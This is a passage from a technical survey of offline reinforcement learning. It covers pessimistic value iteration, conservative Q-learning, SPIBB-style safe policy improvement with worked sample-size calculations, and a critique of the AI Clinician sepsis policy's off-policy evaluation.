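In *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to simulated robots. They train ten neural-network models of the environment, give them equal prior weight, and repeatedly sample among them to generate artificial experience. A separate penalty keeps the new policy close to the behavior policy. Their method averaged 91.2 on 18 datasets from D4RL, a standard benchmark where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. The best cautious method in the comparison averaged 88.2.

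These methods do not provide a high-confidence guarantee. In the three-outcome example, the average return is 0.19, but the return is lower than that in 38% of the plausible models. If another action were certain to return 0.17, a planner that maximizes the average would still choose the uncertain action, while a planner with δ = 0.2 would choose the certain one. In robot experiments, Lin and colleagues found that the models consistently predicted a higher return than the policy achieved, so the prediction could not have served as a lower bound.

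Taking a low quantile over the ten models would not supply the missing guarantee. The weights reflect how well each model agrees with the algorithm's current value estimates, whereas an ordinary posterior would weight each model by how well it predicts the recorded transitions. The weights are also so concentrated that, on the simulated running robot, the ten models were equivalent to two or fewer equally weighted ones, which is too few to estimate a 5% quantile.

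## Pessimistic learning in large state spaces, 2019 to 2026

Planning over a set of models becomes impractical when there are too many states to list. Pessimistic learning applies similar caution by directly lowering each estimated value according to its uncertainty, then choosing the action with the highest lowered value.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. One action averaged 0.60 over 1,000 trials, and another averaged 0.80 over five. Hoeffding's inequality gives 95% lower bounds of about 0.56 and 0.25, so a pessimistic learner chooses the first action. For both bounds to hold together with 95% confidence, each can be allowed a failure probability of 0.025, which lowers the second bound to 0.19 and hardly changes the first.

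A learner that maximizes lower bounds chooses the action with the highest one. If all the bounds hold, that action's true value is at least its own bound, which is at least the best action's bound. The loss is therefore at most the gap between the best action's true value and its lower bound. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, conclude more generally that such a learner loses value only by underestimating the best option.

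Choosing the action with the highest average reward has no such protection. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the best action always gives a reward of 0.5, and every other action gives 1 a quarter of the time and otherwise 0. If the data contain 980 trials of the best action and one trial of each of 20 others, there is a 99.7% chance that at least one of the 20 gave a reward of 1. The learner will then choose an action whose expected reward is 0.25. The lower-bound rule chooses the best action, because the lower bound for an action tried only once is below zero.

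### Pessimistic value iteration

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, extend the rule to runs of L decisions with rewards between 0 and 1. Their algorithm works backward from the last decision, as fitted Q-evaluation does, starting with V̂_{L+1} = 0. At each step t it does the following:

1. Estimate the value of each action in each state by averaging r_t + V̂_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) over the records, or by regression if there are many states.
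2. Subtract a penalty Γ_t(s,a).
3. Limit the result to between 0 and L − t + 1, the most that the remaining steps can earn.
4. In each state, choose the action with the highest result, and use that result as V̂_t(s).

The penalties must be large enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, they cover the errors of step 1 in all states, actions and decisions at once.

Suppose an agent chooses between the two actions above in a final state. That state is then worth 0.56 after the penalty. An earlier action reached it in 450 of 500 trials and otherwise ended the run with no reward. The earlier action's estimated value is 0.9 × 0.56 ≈ 0.50, and a penalty of 0.05 lowers this to 0.45.

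To see what the penalties achieve, let e_t(s,a) be the true average of r_t + V̂_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) minus the penalized estimate. If the penalties cover the errors, e_t lies between 0 and 2Γ_t. The loss of the learned policy π̂ relative to a comparison policy π is at most

Σ E_π[ e_t(s_t,a_t) ] − Σ E_π̂[ e_t(s_t,a_t) ],

where each expectation follows the states and actions that the named policy would visit. Without penalties, e_t can be negative, and π̂ tends to go exactly where it is negative because the records overstate the value there. Jin and colleagues call this effect spurious correlation. With penalties, e_t is never negative, so the second sum can only reduce the loss. This leaves

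ρ(π) − ρ(π̂) ≤ 2 Σ E_π[ Γ_t(s_t,a_t) ].

The bound includes only the uncertainty along the comparison policy's own path, so gaps in the records elsewhere do not affect it. Jin and colleagues compare π̂ with the best policy, but Jiang and Xie show that the argument works for any comparison policy. If the records contain little about the best policy, π̂ still competes with the best of the policies they do cover.

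For large state spaces, Jin and colleagues describe each state and action by a list of d features, φ(s,a), and assume that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in them. The penalty is

Γ_t(s,a) = β √( φ(s,a)ᵀ Λ_t⁻¹ φ(s,a) ),

where Λ_t is the identity matrix plus the sum of φφᵀ over the records for step t. With one feature for each state-action pair, this is β/√(n + 1) for a pair with n records. With other features, records of one state also reduce the uncertainty about similar states. The loss bound then exceeds what any algorithm could guarantee on the hardest problems by at most a factor of β and a constant.

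### Which states the records must cover

Rashidinejad and colleagues measure coverage with one number for each policy. Let d_π(s,a) be the discounted share of time that policy π spends in state s taking action a, and let μ(s,a) be the share of the records with that state and action. The concentrability coefficient C_π is the smallest number for which

d_π(s,a) ≤ C_π · μ(s,a) for all s and a.

If half of the recorded runs come from π, then C_π is at most 2, whatever the other half contains. Single-policy coverage requires a small C_π only for the policy the user wants to match, while all-policy coverage requires it for every policy. Learners that act on their highest estimates need all-policy coverage, which may be unattainable. For example, if a problem has 20 successive choices between two actions, and each action leads to a new branch, then for any dataset some policy has a C_π of at least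 2²⁰, about a million.

C_π can be infinite even when the data are informative. Suppose the records contain doses of 1 and 3, and the new policy always gives a dose of 2. If the value is linear in the dose, the recorded doses determine the value of a dose of 2. Jiang and Xie therefore also use a coefficient that compares errors instead of visits. It is the largest factor by which a candidate function's average squared error can grow between the records and the new policy's path. This coefficient is finite in the dose example, but it gives no protection if the linear assumption is false.

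### Pessimism about the whole run

Pessimistic value iteration underestimates each state's value separately, so the penalties add up even if the underlying errors could not all occur together. Rectangular ambiguity sets have the same fault. Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, require an underestimate only for the value at the start of the run.

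Their method starts with a set F of candidate value functions. The Bellman error of a function f under policy π is the difference between f(s,a) and the true average of r + γf(s′,a′), where a′ is π's next action. This error is zero everywhere when f is π's true value function. For each policy, the method keeps the functions in F with a small average squared Bellman error on the records and takes the lowest return that any of them predicts. It then chooses the policy for which this lowest prediction is highest.

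Feng and colleagues had used a similar set to build an interval for one policy's value. Here the threshold is large enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy's set contains that policy's true value function, so the lower bounds remain valid after a search over policies.

Measuring the Bellman error from records is difficult because the next state is random. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or a state worth 1. Its correct value of 0.5 differs from the observed outcome by 0.5 every time, so the average squared difference is 0.25 even though the Bellman error is zero. Xie and colleagues estimate this unavoidable part as the smallest average squared difference between any function in F and the same outcomes, and subtract it.

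The subtraction is accurate if F is Bellman complete, meaning that the Bellman update of any function in F is also in F. Otherwise the subtraction may remove too much, which leaves wrong functions in the set. The true value function also stays in the set if F contains it. Jiang and Xie point out that the lower bound is therefore still valid without completeness, though it may be far too low.

Pessimistic value iteration needs a stronger assumption because subtracting a penalty can produce a function outside F. Its proofs usually require F to contain the Bellman update of any function, even one outside F. In linear problems with few actions, Xie and colleagues' method also needs fewer records than pessimistic value iteration, by a factor of about d. Searching every policy is infeasible, so they also propose a practical version that alternates between finding the most pessimistic value function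 for the current policy and shifting probability toward actions with high values under that function. *OPRIDE* (2026), a method for learning from preference judgments, still uses Bellman-consistent pessimism as a base algorithm.

### Conservative Q-learning

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build pessimism into the training of a neural network. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) needs fewer than 20 extra lines of code in standard programs. It chooses the value function Q that minimizes

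α ( E_π[Q(s,a)] − E_b[Q(s,a)] ) + ½ E_b[ (Q(s,a) − target)² ].

E_π and E_b are both averages over recorded states, but E_π uses actions from the new policy and E_b uses the recorded actions. The target is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The first term lowers the values of actions that the new policy favors and raises those of recorded actions.

In a small problem where the records include every action, each update sets

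Q(s,a) = target − α ( π(a|s)/π̂_b(a|s) − 1 ),

where π̂_b(a|s) is the observed frequency of action a in state s. Suppose the records contain one action 90% of the time and another 10%, while the new policy takes each half the time. With α = 0.1, the common action's value rises by 0.04 and the rare action's falls by 0.40. The average under the new policy falls by 0.18.

This adjustment depends on proportions rather than counts, so it is the same whether the state occurs ten times or ten thousand, even though the sampling error is much larger with ten. SPIBB, by contrast, compares each count with a threshold. Kumar and colleagues prove that CQL's value estimate is a lower bound if α is large enough, but a single α must be large enough for every recorded state, including the rarest.

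In the CQL paper's experiments, the method often reached two to five times the final return of earlier methods. On several datasets of human behavior, it was the only method that outperformed copying the recorded actions.

Papers of this kind often include a theorem on "safe policy improvement". For example, Kumar and colleagues and *Conservative State Value Estimation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which penalizes states instead of actions, both prove guarantees of the baseline form with a slack ζ. But the baseline in these theorems is π̂_b, the policy estimated from the records, which may differ from the policy in use. If a state occurs only once in the records, for instance, π̂_b always takes the action recorded there. Such a theorem is also of little use to someone deciding whether to deploy a policy unless they can calculate ζ.

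### Theorems without a usable number

The minimum α that CQL's theorem requires depends on a constant, which in turn depends on the unknown variability of rewards and transitions. Suppose this constant is 1, γ = 0.95, rewards are at most 1, and the state in the example occurs 100 times. Then α must be at least 1.1, which lowers the average value by 2 at that step. If every state were similar, the reductions would add up to 40 over a run, although no return can exceed 20. In practice, users tune α for good results, and the proof does not cover the values they choose.

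Jin and colleagues set β = c·dL√ln(2dLK/δ) for K recorded runs, but do not specify the constant c. For 100 states, four actions, ten decisions, 1,000 runs and δ = 0.05, β is about 17,400 even if c = 1. If the best policy follows a single path and the records contain each of its steps 399 times, the loss bound is also about 17,400, although the largest possible loss is 10.

For one-decision problems with several contexts, Rashidinejad and colleagues use the penalty √(2000 ln(2SA/δ)/n), whose constant they chose for the proof. With ten contexts (S), two actions (A) and δ = 0.05, the penalty exceeds 1, the largest possible reward, until an action has about 13,400 records (n) in a context.

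Xie and colleagues' threshold for the squared Bellman error is also partly explicit:

139 V_max² ln( |F||Π|/δ )/n + 39 ε_F,

where V_max is the largest possible return, |F| and |Π| are the numbers of candidate functions and policies, and n is the number of recorded transitions. The last term, ε_F, measures how badly F fits the true value functions, which the user does not know. Suppose it is zero, there are a million functions and a million policies, and V_max = 1. With 100,000 transitions and δ = 0.05, the threshold is 0.043, which allows an error of about 0.2 per step. With γ = 0.95, errors of that size can misstate the return by about 4 even under perfect coverage. Reducing this to 0.05 would take roughly 680 million transitions.

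Pessimistic value iteration can give a usable number in small problems. If the penalties cover the errors, V̂₁ at the starting state is a lower confidence bound on the performance of π̂. For one version of their algorithm, Jin and colleagues use a separate part of the records for each decision, so that V̂_{t+1} does not depend on the records for step t. In a problem with S states and A actions, Hoeffding's inequality then gives a fully explicit penalty:

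Γ_t(s,a) = (L − t + 1) √( ln(2SAL/δ)/(2n) ).

Suppose that, with the same 100 states, four actions and ten decisions, the chosen policy follows one path with 10,000 usable records at each step. The penalties then put the certified return 1.35 below the estimate, on a scale from 0 to 10. This takes 100,000 recorded runs of that path, because each decision uses a tenth of the records.

When no such calculation is available, the user can still treat the learned policy as a candidate for a held-out test.

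### What cannot be learned from a value function class

Completeness is a strong assumption, and enlarging F may make it harder to satisfy, because the Bellman update of each added function must also be in F. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, notes that users can rarely check whether it holds. Assuming only that F contains the true value function would be more natural.

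That assumption is too weak for fitted Q-evaluation, even with unlimited data. Suppose there are two states, both of which lead to the second, and every reward is zero. Let the candidate functions assign the value θ to the first state and 2θ to the second. The true function, θ = 0, is among them. If the records cover both states equally, each regression multiplies θ by 1.2γ. With γ = 0.95, θ diverges, growing by 14% at every iteration.

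Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) proved that, for any algorithm, the number of records needed to evaluate a policy can grow exponentially with the horizon. This holds even if every policy's value function is linear in known features and the records cover all feature directions well.

The construction hides a tiny signal at the last step and magnifies it at each earlier step. At every step, the records contain d states of equal value, one for each feature. All of them lead to a single state at the next step that is missing from the records and whose features all equal 1/√d. By linearity, this missing state is worth √d times as much as each recorded state at that same step, and its own unrecorded rewards make up the difference. Over L steps, the signal grows by a factor of d^(L/2).

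With d = 4 and L = 20, an average reward of one millionth at the last step becomes a return of about 1 at the start. The recorded rewards at that step are +1 or −1, so distinguishing their average from zero takes on the order of a trillion records.

Foster and colleagues (2021) showed that a small C_π does not solve the problem either. Their construction divides a very large set of states into hidden groups that behave differently. Only repeated observations of the same states could reveal the groups, and with enough states these almost never occur. Environments with different correct answers then produce records that look alike. A valid lower bound can still exist, but it must be low enough to hold in every environment consistent with the records.

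Jiang and Xie note that the usual methods cannot choose between two candidate value functions, even when one is exactly right, because two functions seldom form a Bellman-complete set. BVFT can choose between them by grouping states and actions to which both functions assign similar values. However, the data must cover a policy's path in the simplified problem that this grouping creates, a condition that is hard to interpret or check. This also makes it difficult to choose a network design or a penalty from offline data alone.

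### Is pessimism the best rule?

Xiao and colleagues (2021) proved that in problems with a single decision, pessimism is minimax optimal, but so is choosing the action with the highest average or even the highest upper bound. A method is minimax optimal if its worst-case loss is the smallest possible, up to a constant factor.

The worst case depends on the action recorded least often, which any rule can misjudge. In the opening example, the second action averaged 0.80 over five trials. A pessimistic rule would lose 0.20 by rejecting it if its true value is 0.80, and a rule that chooses the higher average would lose 0.20 by accepting it if its true value is 0.40.

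The reply is that the worst case over all problems ignores how uneven the records usually are. People tend to take sensible actions more often, so good actions are often well recorded. Pessimism then loses little, whereas choosing the action with the highest average may pick one of many rare actions, as in the example with 20 of them. Xiao and colleagues themselves defend pessimism with a criterion that weights each problem by how hard it is to estimate the best action's value.

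Pessimism is not always best, even when some actions are recorded more often than others. If the best action makes up two thirds of 100 records, choosing the most frequent action fails with probability below 0.3%, however noisy the rewards are. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no single setting of the lower-bound rule can match this and also do as well as possible when the best action is less common. But they also prove that with two or more contexts, the rule is optimal up to logarithmic factors at every level of coverage.

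Penalties that are too large also lead to worse policies. *Near-optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Representation* (2022) compares pessimistic value iteration with a version whose penalty accounts for the variance of outcomes. In simulations with horizons of 20, 30 and 50 decisions, the variance-aware version did better, and its advantage grew with the horizon. But it outperformed methods with no penalty only when the dataset was large.

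Neither approach has a working guarantee with neural networks. Jiang and Xie explain that finding the most pessimistic value function is a difficult optimization problem, so programs replace it with standard updates that the proofs do not cover. Penalties for individual states need reliable error bounds on the network's predictions, which are hard to obtain. Many programs instead penalize the logarithm of the ratio between the new and old action probabilities. This is a weak restraint, because making an action a thousand times more likely adds only 6.9 to the logarithm. On D4RL, Lin and colleagues slightly outperformed cautious methods by averaging over plausible models.

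Part of the disagreement is about what to optimize. Suppose one action always returns 0.5, and the data don't reveal whether another always returns 0 or always returns 1. Choosing either action every time can leave the user 0.5 short of the best choice, while choosing each half the time limits the average shortfall to 0.25. Randomizing is therefore better for a user who wants to minimize worst-case regret. But it guarantees an average return of only 0.25, so the first action is better for a user who needs a guaranteed return, because it always returns 0.5.

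## How many samples the improvement guarantee needs, 2019 to 2026

Many theorems on pessimistic learning contain constants that a user cannot calculate. The guarantee for SPIBB, which copies the baseline wherever an action has fewer than N∧ records, has no such constant, so a user can work out in advance how much data it needs. Nobody knows the predicted improvement beforehand, so the calculation sets it to zero. Solving the formula for the slack ζ then gives

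N∧ = ( 32 V_max² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²) ) · ln( 2SA·2^S/δ ).

With 100 states, four actions, V_max = 1, γ = 0.95, δ = 0.1 and ζ = 0.1, the fraction is 1.28 million and the logarithm is 78.3, so N∧ is about 100 million. The data must contain that many examples of every state-action pair where the policy can change.

The fraction is large because of the factors 1/ζ² = 100 and 1/(1 − γ)² = 400. Doubling the permitted loss or halving the horizon would cut the requirement to a quarter. The 2^S term contributes 69.3 of the logarithm's 78.3, so the requirement grows almost in proportion to the number of states. Raising the confidence by lowering δ from 0.1 to 0.001 adds only 6%. If the estimated model predicts a gain of 0.1, the requirement falls to 25 million records per pair.

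Scholl and colleagues did this calculation for Wet Chicken, a 25-state waterfall problem. They report a threshold of 1,832,114 for ζ = 8 and δ = 0.05, but the formula gives that number for δ = 0.95. For δ = 0.05, it gives about 2.07 million. When they tuned the threshold for performance instead, the best value was 7. Even with two million records, the guarantee would be weak. Their baseline scores 29.5, so a loss of 8 would leave the new policy at 21.5, barely above the 20.7 of a uniformly random policy.

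Users therefore set N∧ by hand, and *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes this as the practical alternative. Replacing the counts with a learned model of the environment does not remove the difficulty. In *Deep SPI* (2025), the required number of recorded steps does not depend directly on the number of states, but it grows with the square of the average episode length. It also depends on how sharply values can change between states, which users seldom know.

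### Splitting transitions into two-way steps

The term 2^S comes from Weissman's inequality, which has to cover every set of possible next states. In *More for Less*, Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues avoid this term by splitting each transition into steps with two outcomes each.

Suppose an action leads to states 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. In the transformed model, the action leads either to state 1 or to an auxiliary state, with probability 0.5 each. From the auxiliary state, the run moves to state 2 with probability 0.6 or to state 3 with probability 0.4. State 2 is still reached with probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Auxiliary states involve no choice of action, give no reward and add no discounting, so every policy performs as before. The transformation is used only in the proof, and the user runs ordinary SPIBB.

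With two outcomes per step, 2^S becomes 2² = 4. In exchange, the union bound has to cover up to S²A² state-action pairs instead of SA. The logarithm becomes

ln( 8S²A²/δ ),

which is 16.4 in the 100-state example, so the threshold falls to about 21 million. This is 4.8 times lower than SPIBB's threshold. The paper speaks of a factor of 10 at around a hundred states, but for this bound its formulas reach that factor only at about 250 states.

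A second bound relies on each two-way step having only one unknown probability, p. Starting from a uniform prior, k₁ records of one outcome and k₂ of the other give p a beta distribution with parameters k₁ + 1 and k₂ + 1. Wienhöft and colleagues calculate the width of an interval that contains p with the required probability, using the widest case, in which the two counts are equal. The resulting bound is tighter than Weissman's inequality and lowers the threshold to about 16 million.

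The proof behind both figures seems to have a gap. SPIBB's proof treats everything between two well-recorded choices as one long transition, which may end in any state. Wienhöft and colleagues do the same, and their long transitions pass through the auxiliary states. A long transition can then again end in many different states, but the bound allows for only two. The logarithmic growth may still be right, but the figures of 21 million and 16 million are provisional.

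Wienhöft and colleagues acknowledge that such thresholds are infeasible, so their experiments start from one set by hand. They calculated the ζ that SPIBB's formula gives for it, then found the lower thresholds that give the same ζ under the new bounds. On the 25-state gridworld with δ = 0.1, a threshold of 100 becomes 55 under the two-successor bound. They ran each setting 1,000 times on the gridworld, on Wet Chicken and on a 376-state resource-gathering problem. With the beta bound, SPIBB began to improve on the gridworld baseline with about half the data. On all three problems, the reduction in data needed roughly matched the reduction in the threshold.

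This gain comes entirely from the lower threshold, which a user could have set by hand. At such thresholds, SPIBB's allowance for error on the gridworld is far larger than any possible loss, so keeping ζ the same preserves a guarantee that rules out no outcome.

### A budget for change, and a faulty proof

SPIBB either freezes an action's probability or leaves it free. In *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes replace this rule with a budget ε for each state:

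Σ e(s,a) · |π(a|s) − π_b(a|s)| ≤ ε,

where the sum runs over actions and the error e(s,a) shrinks with the square root of the number of records.

In the earlier SPIBB example, actions A, B and C had 24, 12 and 4 records and estimated values of 4, 6 and 9. If the error e is one divided by the square root of the count, the errors are 0.20, 0.29 and 0.50. Moving probability m from A to C uses 0.70m of the error budget, so with a budget of 0.1, C's probability can rise from 0.10 to 0.24, whereas SPIBB left it at 0.10.

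The exact version of Soft-SPIBB solves a linear program in each state. A much faster version moves probability from the worst action to the one with the largest gain per unit of error. On random problems with 50 states and a strong baseline, the fast version beat SPIBB on average and in the worst 1% of datasets. A neural-network version of Soft-SPIBB also beat the neural-network version of SPIBB on the simulated helicopter.

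The guarantee for a policy that results from repeated improvement steps relies on an assumption that does not always hold. The proof assumes that the expected error at the next state and action is at most κ times the present error, with κ below 1/γ. With γ = 0.95, the expected error may therefore grow by only about 5% per step. Scholl and colleagues gave a counterexample in which an action leads to one of two end states with equal probability. Each end state receives about half the visits, so its error is about √2 ≈ 1.41 times as large. They also checked the random problems from the original experiments and found no combination of baseline and dataset that satisfied the assumption for any γ above 0.6.

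Nadjahi and colleagues had a second theorem, which instead requires the new policy to be advantageous. This means that in every state its actions must be at least as good on average as the baseline's, assuming that the baseline takes over afterward. That proof applied Hoeffding's inequality to values from the estimated model, which are not averages of independent observations. Scholl and colleagues replaced them with the average return recorded after each visit and added the advantage condition to the algorithm. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is then at most εG_max/(1 − γ), where G_max is the largest possible magnitude of a return and

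e(s,a) = √( (2/n(s,a)) · ln( 2SA/δ ) ).

The 2^S term drops out because this proof needs only each action's value under the baseline, not its full distribution over next states. With G_max = 1 in the 100-state example, a permitted loss of 0.1 gives a budget of 0.005. At that budget, moving all the probability from one action to another takes 2.9 million records of each action, while moving a tenth of it takes 29,000.

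Scholl and colleagues tested the corrected method on Wet Chicken with settings that make its bound meaningful. They left out SPIBB because it would have returned the baseline. They included DUIPI, an older method that estimates the variance of each action's value and subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from that value. The table gives the average performance in the worst 1% of 10,000 repetitions. The baseline scores 29.5 and the best policy 43.1.

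| Recorded steps | Corrected Soft-SPIBB, Hoeffding | Corrected Soft-SPIBB, empirical Bernstein | DUIPI | DUIPI's lower bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 | 29.6 | 29.6 | 29.7 | 25.2 |
| 100,000 | 30.4 | 30.9 | 30.1 | 29.5 |
| 500,000 | 31.4 | 33.7 | 37.7 | 37.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 32.1 | 35.4 | 38.0 | 37.6 |

The guaranteed level for Soft-SPIBB was 21.5 throughout. All the bounds held in every repetition. With 500,000 steps, or an average of 4,000 per state-action pair, DUIPI could certify a large improvement, but its bound is approximate because it assumes normally distributed values and ignores correlations between them. The corrected Soft-SPIBB theorem requires the returns recorded for a pair to be independent. Returns from nearby visits in one long run share many rewards, so a strict user would have to count only visits that are far apart.

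### Using known structure

*Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* reduces the data needed by using what the user already knows about the environment. On an icy grid, for example, the chance of slipping may be the same on every square. The user needs to know which state-action pairs share this chance, but not its value. Engelen, Pérez and Suilen pool the records of those pairs before comparing the count with N∧. If all 400 pairs in the 100-state example shared one distribution, 21 million records in total would average about 52,000 per pair.

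The second technique discards actions that cannot be best, whatever the transition probabilities are. It compares the worst case, where every transition turns out as badly as possible, with the best case, where every transition turns out as well as possible. For example, if good choices guarantee a return of at least 0 from a state even in the worst case, and one action leads to −190 even in the best case, the user can remove that action without any data. A more exact test with a logic solver was impractical because checking a single state-action pair took six hours.

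Engelen and colleagues ran 1,024 repetitions on each of five problems, with N∧ = 200. Pooling reduced the data needed by more than two orders of magnitude in a gridworld and in a 20-round game of rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent. Discarding actions reduced it by about two orders of magnitude in a taxi problem and in Pac-Man but had no effect on the other three problems.

Pooling also lets one wrong estimate affect many states at once. In the taxi, resource-gathering and rock-paper-scissors problems, some policies in the worst 1% and 10% of repetitions fell below the baseline, and by more with pooling than with ordinary SPIBB. Raising the threshold to 1,000 in the rock-paper-scissors game suppressed the effect.

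Engelen and colleagues stress that every loss stayed within the permitted ζ. With δ = 0.05, ζ was about 2,895 in the taxi problem. In rock-paper-scissors it was 41 with a threshold of 200 and 19 with a threshold of 1,000. The opponent plays one move with probability 0.4 and each of the others with probability 0.3. A win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, so the best reply gains 0.1 per round on average and the worst loses 0.1. Over 20 rounds, the performances of any two policies differ by at most about 4, so no policy could have violated either limit.

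### Changing only the well-recorded decisions

*Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (Sharma, Benac and colleagues, 2024) leaves most decisions to whoever makes them now. Its program considers an action only if it has at least N∧ records and its estimated value is no lower than the behavior policy's average in that state. States with such an action are called decision points. In all other states the program defers to the current decision-maker, such as a doctor, and it doesn't need a formula for that person's policy.

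The decision-point method plans from one decision point to the next and treats everything in between as part of the environment. This helps when a common action leads to many states that are each rare in the data. A pessimistic learner may lower the value of each of those states and reject the action, even though the data contain plenty of evidence about the returns that follow it. The decision-point method uses those returns directly.

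With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is at most

(V_max/(1 − γ)) · √( ln(C/δ)/N∧ ),

where C is the number of pairs with at least N∧ records. In the 100-state example, a permitted loss of 0.1 requires 330,000 records per pair if all 400 pairs count, and 210,000 if only 20 do. Sharma and colleagues emphasize that C is often small, but C appears only inside the logarithm. Most of the saving over SPIBB comes from estimating returns instead of transition probabilities. C also comes from the same data as the returns, which a strict proof would have to allow for, so counting all the pairs is the more cautious choice.

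The table compares the records needed for each pair that changes, with the other settings as before.

| Bound | 100 states | 1,000 states |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SPIBB | 100 million | 900 million |
| Two-successor | 21 million | 27 million |
| Beta distribution | 16 million | 22 million |
| Corrected Soft-SPIBB, complete switch of action | 2.9 million | 3.6 million |
| Decision points, all pairs counted | 0.33 million | 0.42 million |

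Sharma and colleagues tested the decision-point method on a ten-by-ten grid with a "careless" expert, which acts perfectly except in a few states, where it takes the worst action 90% of the time. They drew 500 datasets and chose N∧ = 20 after trying values from 1 to 30. The method did better than its competitors in the worst 5% of datasets and about as well on average. SPIBB did much worse when it had to estimate the expert's policy from the data.

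They also trained the method on 500 intensive-care stays of patients with low blood pressure. With N∧ = 50, it deferred more than 95% of the time and was the only method estimated to outperform the doctors. Its performance was estimated off-policy, not measured.

### Guarantees with a tuned threshold

SPIBB's theorem still holds when N∧ is set by hand, but the ζ given by its formula can be far larger than any possible loss. On Wet Chicken, with the tuned threshold of 7 and δ = 0.05, ζ is about 4,300, while the returns of the best policy and the random one differ by 22. The decision-point bound with N∧ = 20 also permits impossible losses, up to 13 times V_max on a 100-state grid with γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.1. In their performance comparison, Scholl and colleagues tuned Soft-SPIBB with δ = 1, which is a confidence level of zero.

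The theorem also assumes that N∧ is fixed before anyone sees the data. A user who tries ten thresholds and keeps the most promising should allow each a failure probability of δ/10, which raises the logarithm only from 78.3 to 80.6. But in the experiments, the thresholds were tuned against true performance in a simulator, which a user with only a fixed set of records does not know.

The experiments support restricting policy changes where data are scarce, but they do not give a failure probability for a new problem. The worst 1% of 1,000 repetitions is only ten policies, and the results depend on the environments and baselines the researchers chose.

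A user who needs a guarantee can still test the finished policy on held-out data. This works well for policies that rarely depart from the baseline, because their importance weights stay small. If a policy departs from the baseline only once in a run, with an action that the baseline takes half the time, the weight is at most 2, however long the run.

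## Hospital records, changing conditions and tampered data, 2018 to 2026

A held-out test protects the user only if the records meet the assumptions behind the bound. The analyst has to know how likely each recorded action was, and the records have to include whatever influenced both the action and the outcome. Conditions also have to stay the same, and the data have to be genuine. Researchers can build a simulator that meets all these assumptions, but hospital records rarely do, as a dispute over a sepsis policy from 2018 showed.

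### The AI Clinician

Sepsis is an infection that damages the organs. Doctors support blood pressure with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that narrow the blood vessels), but the doses vary widely between doctors. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) used existing records to look for better doses. They trained a policy, the AI Clinician, on 17,083 intensive care admissions in Boston and tested it on 79,073 admissions from 128 other American units.

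The researchers divided up to 72 hours of each stay into four-hour blocks and used 48 measurements to sort the blocks into 750 states. Five dose levels for each of two treatments gave 25 actions. The reward was 100 for survival and −100 for death, with a discount factor of 0.99 per block. The researchers removed transitions that occurred fewer than five times, then computed the policy by ordinary planning in the estimated model.

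The researchers repeated this 500 times with different clusterings, producing 500 policies. For each policy, they used weighted importance sampling and the bootstrap to compute a 95% lower bound on its return from Boston admissions left out of its training, then kept the policy with the highest bound. This bound was above the upper bound for the doctors, and a caption in the paper describes the higher value as guaranteed within the accepted risk. But keeping the highest of 500 approximate bounds repeats the multiple-comparisons error, and they did not correct for it.

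The second database was a fairer test because it played no part in choosing the policy. On that database, the new policy had an estimated performance of 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. The policy would have given vasopressors 30% of the time, while the doctors gave them 17% of the time. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones. According to a news report, *'AI Clinician' can aid doctors in treating sepsis patients*, the system matched or beat the doctors' decisions 98% of the time.

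The figure of 84.5 is hard to believe. In the second database, 16.4% of patients died in hospital, which would give a performance of 67 without discounting. The doctors' performance was 56.9, so discounting must have removed about 15%. With the same discounting, 84.5 would mean almost no deaths. Even without discounting, it would mean that fewer than 8% died. Changing the doses of two standard treatments is unlikely to save so many patients.

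### How many patients the estimate uses

An importance-sampling estimate can rest on very few patients even when the database is large. The effective sample size is roughly the number of equally weighted runs that would give the same precision. For weights w, the usual formula is

(Σw)² / Σw².

In the earlier hospital example, the 90 patients on drug A each have a weight of 0.222 and the ten on drug B each have a weight of 8. The weights sum to 100 and their squares sum to 644, so the effective sample size is 10,000/644, or about 15.5. The standard error of the estimated recovery rate of 0.66 is about 0.12, compared with 0.05 for 100 equally weighted patients.

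Longer treatments make this worse, as in the 20-step example. The patients whose treatment matches the new policy at every decision are mostly those with short stays.

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, measured this on sepsis patients from the same Boston database. Three of them also co-wrote the AI Clinician paper, and the group posted its results before that paper appeared. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had a nonzero weight under the learned policy. Those patients stayed for 3.7 four-hour blocks on average, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients.

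If five of 25 patients die, a 95% confidence interval for the death rate runs from about 7% to 41%, which is too wide to show whether a policy is better than current practice.

Komorowski and colleagues tried to keep more patients by softening their policy, so that it took the recommended action 99% of the time and spread the other 1% over the remaining 24 actions. This gives every patient some weight. But each of those 24 actions has a probability of only 0.0004, so a single treatment that differs from the recommendation cuts a patient's weight by a factor of about 2,400. The added patients therefore contribute little information.

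Gottesman and colleagues also found that never giving either treatment appeared to be the best policy under one weighted estimator. Only patients whom doctors left untreated match this policy, and they were less ill to begin with.

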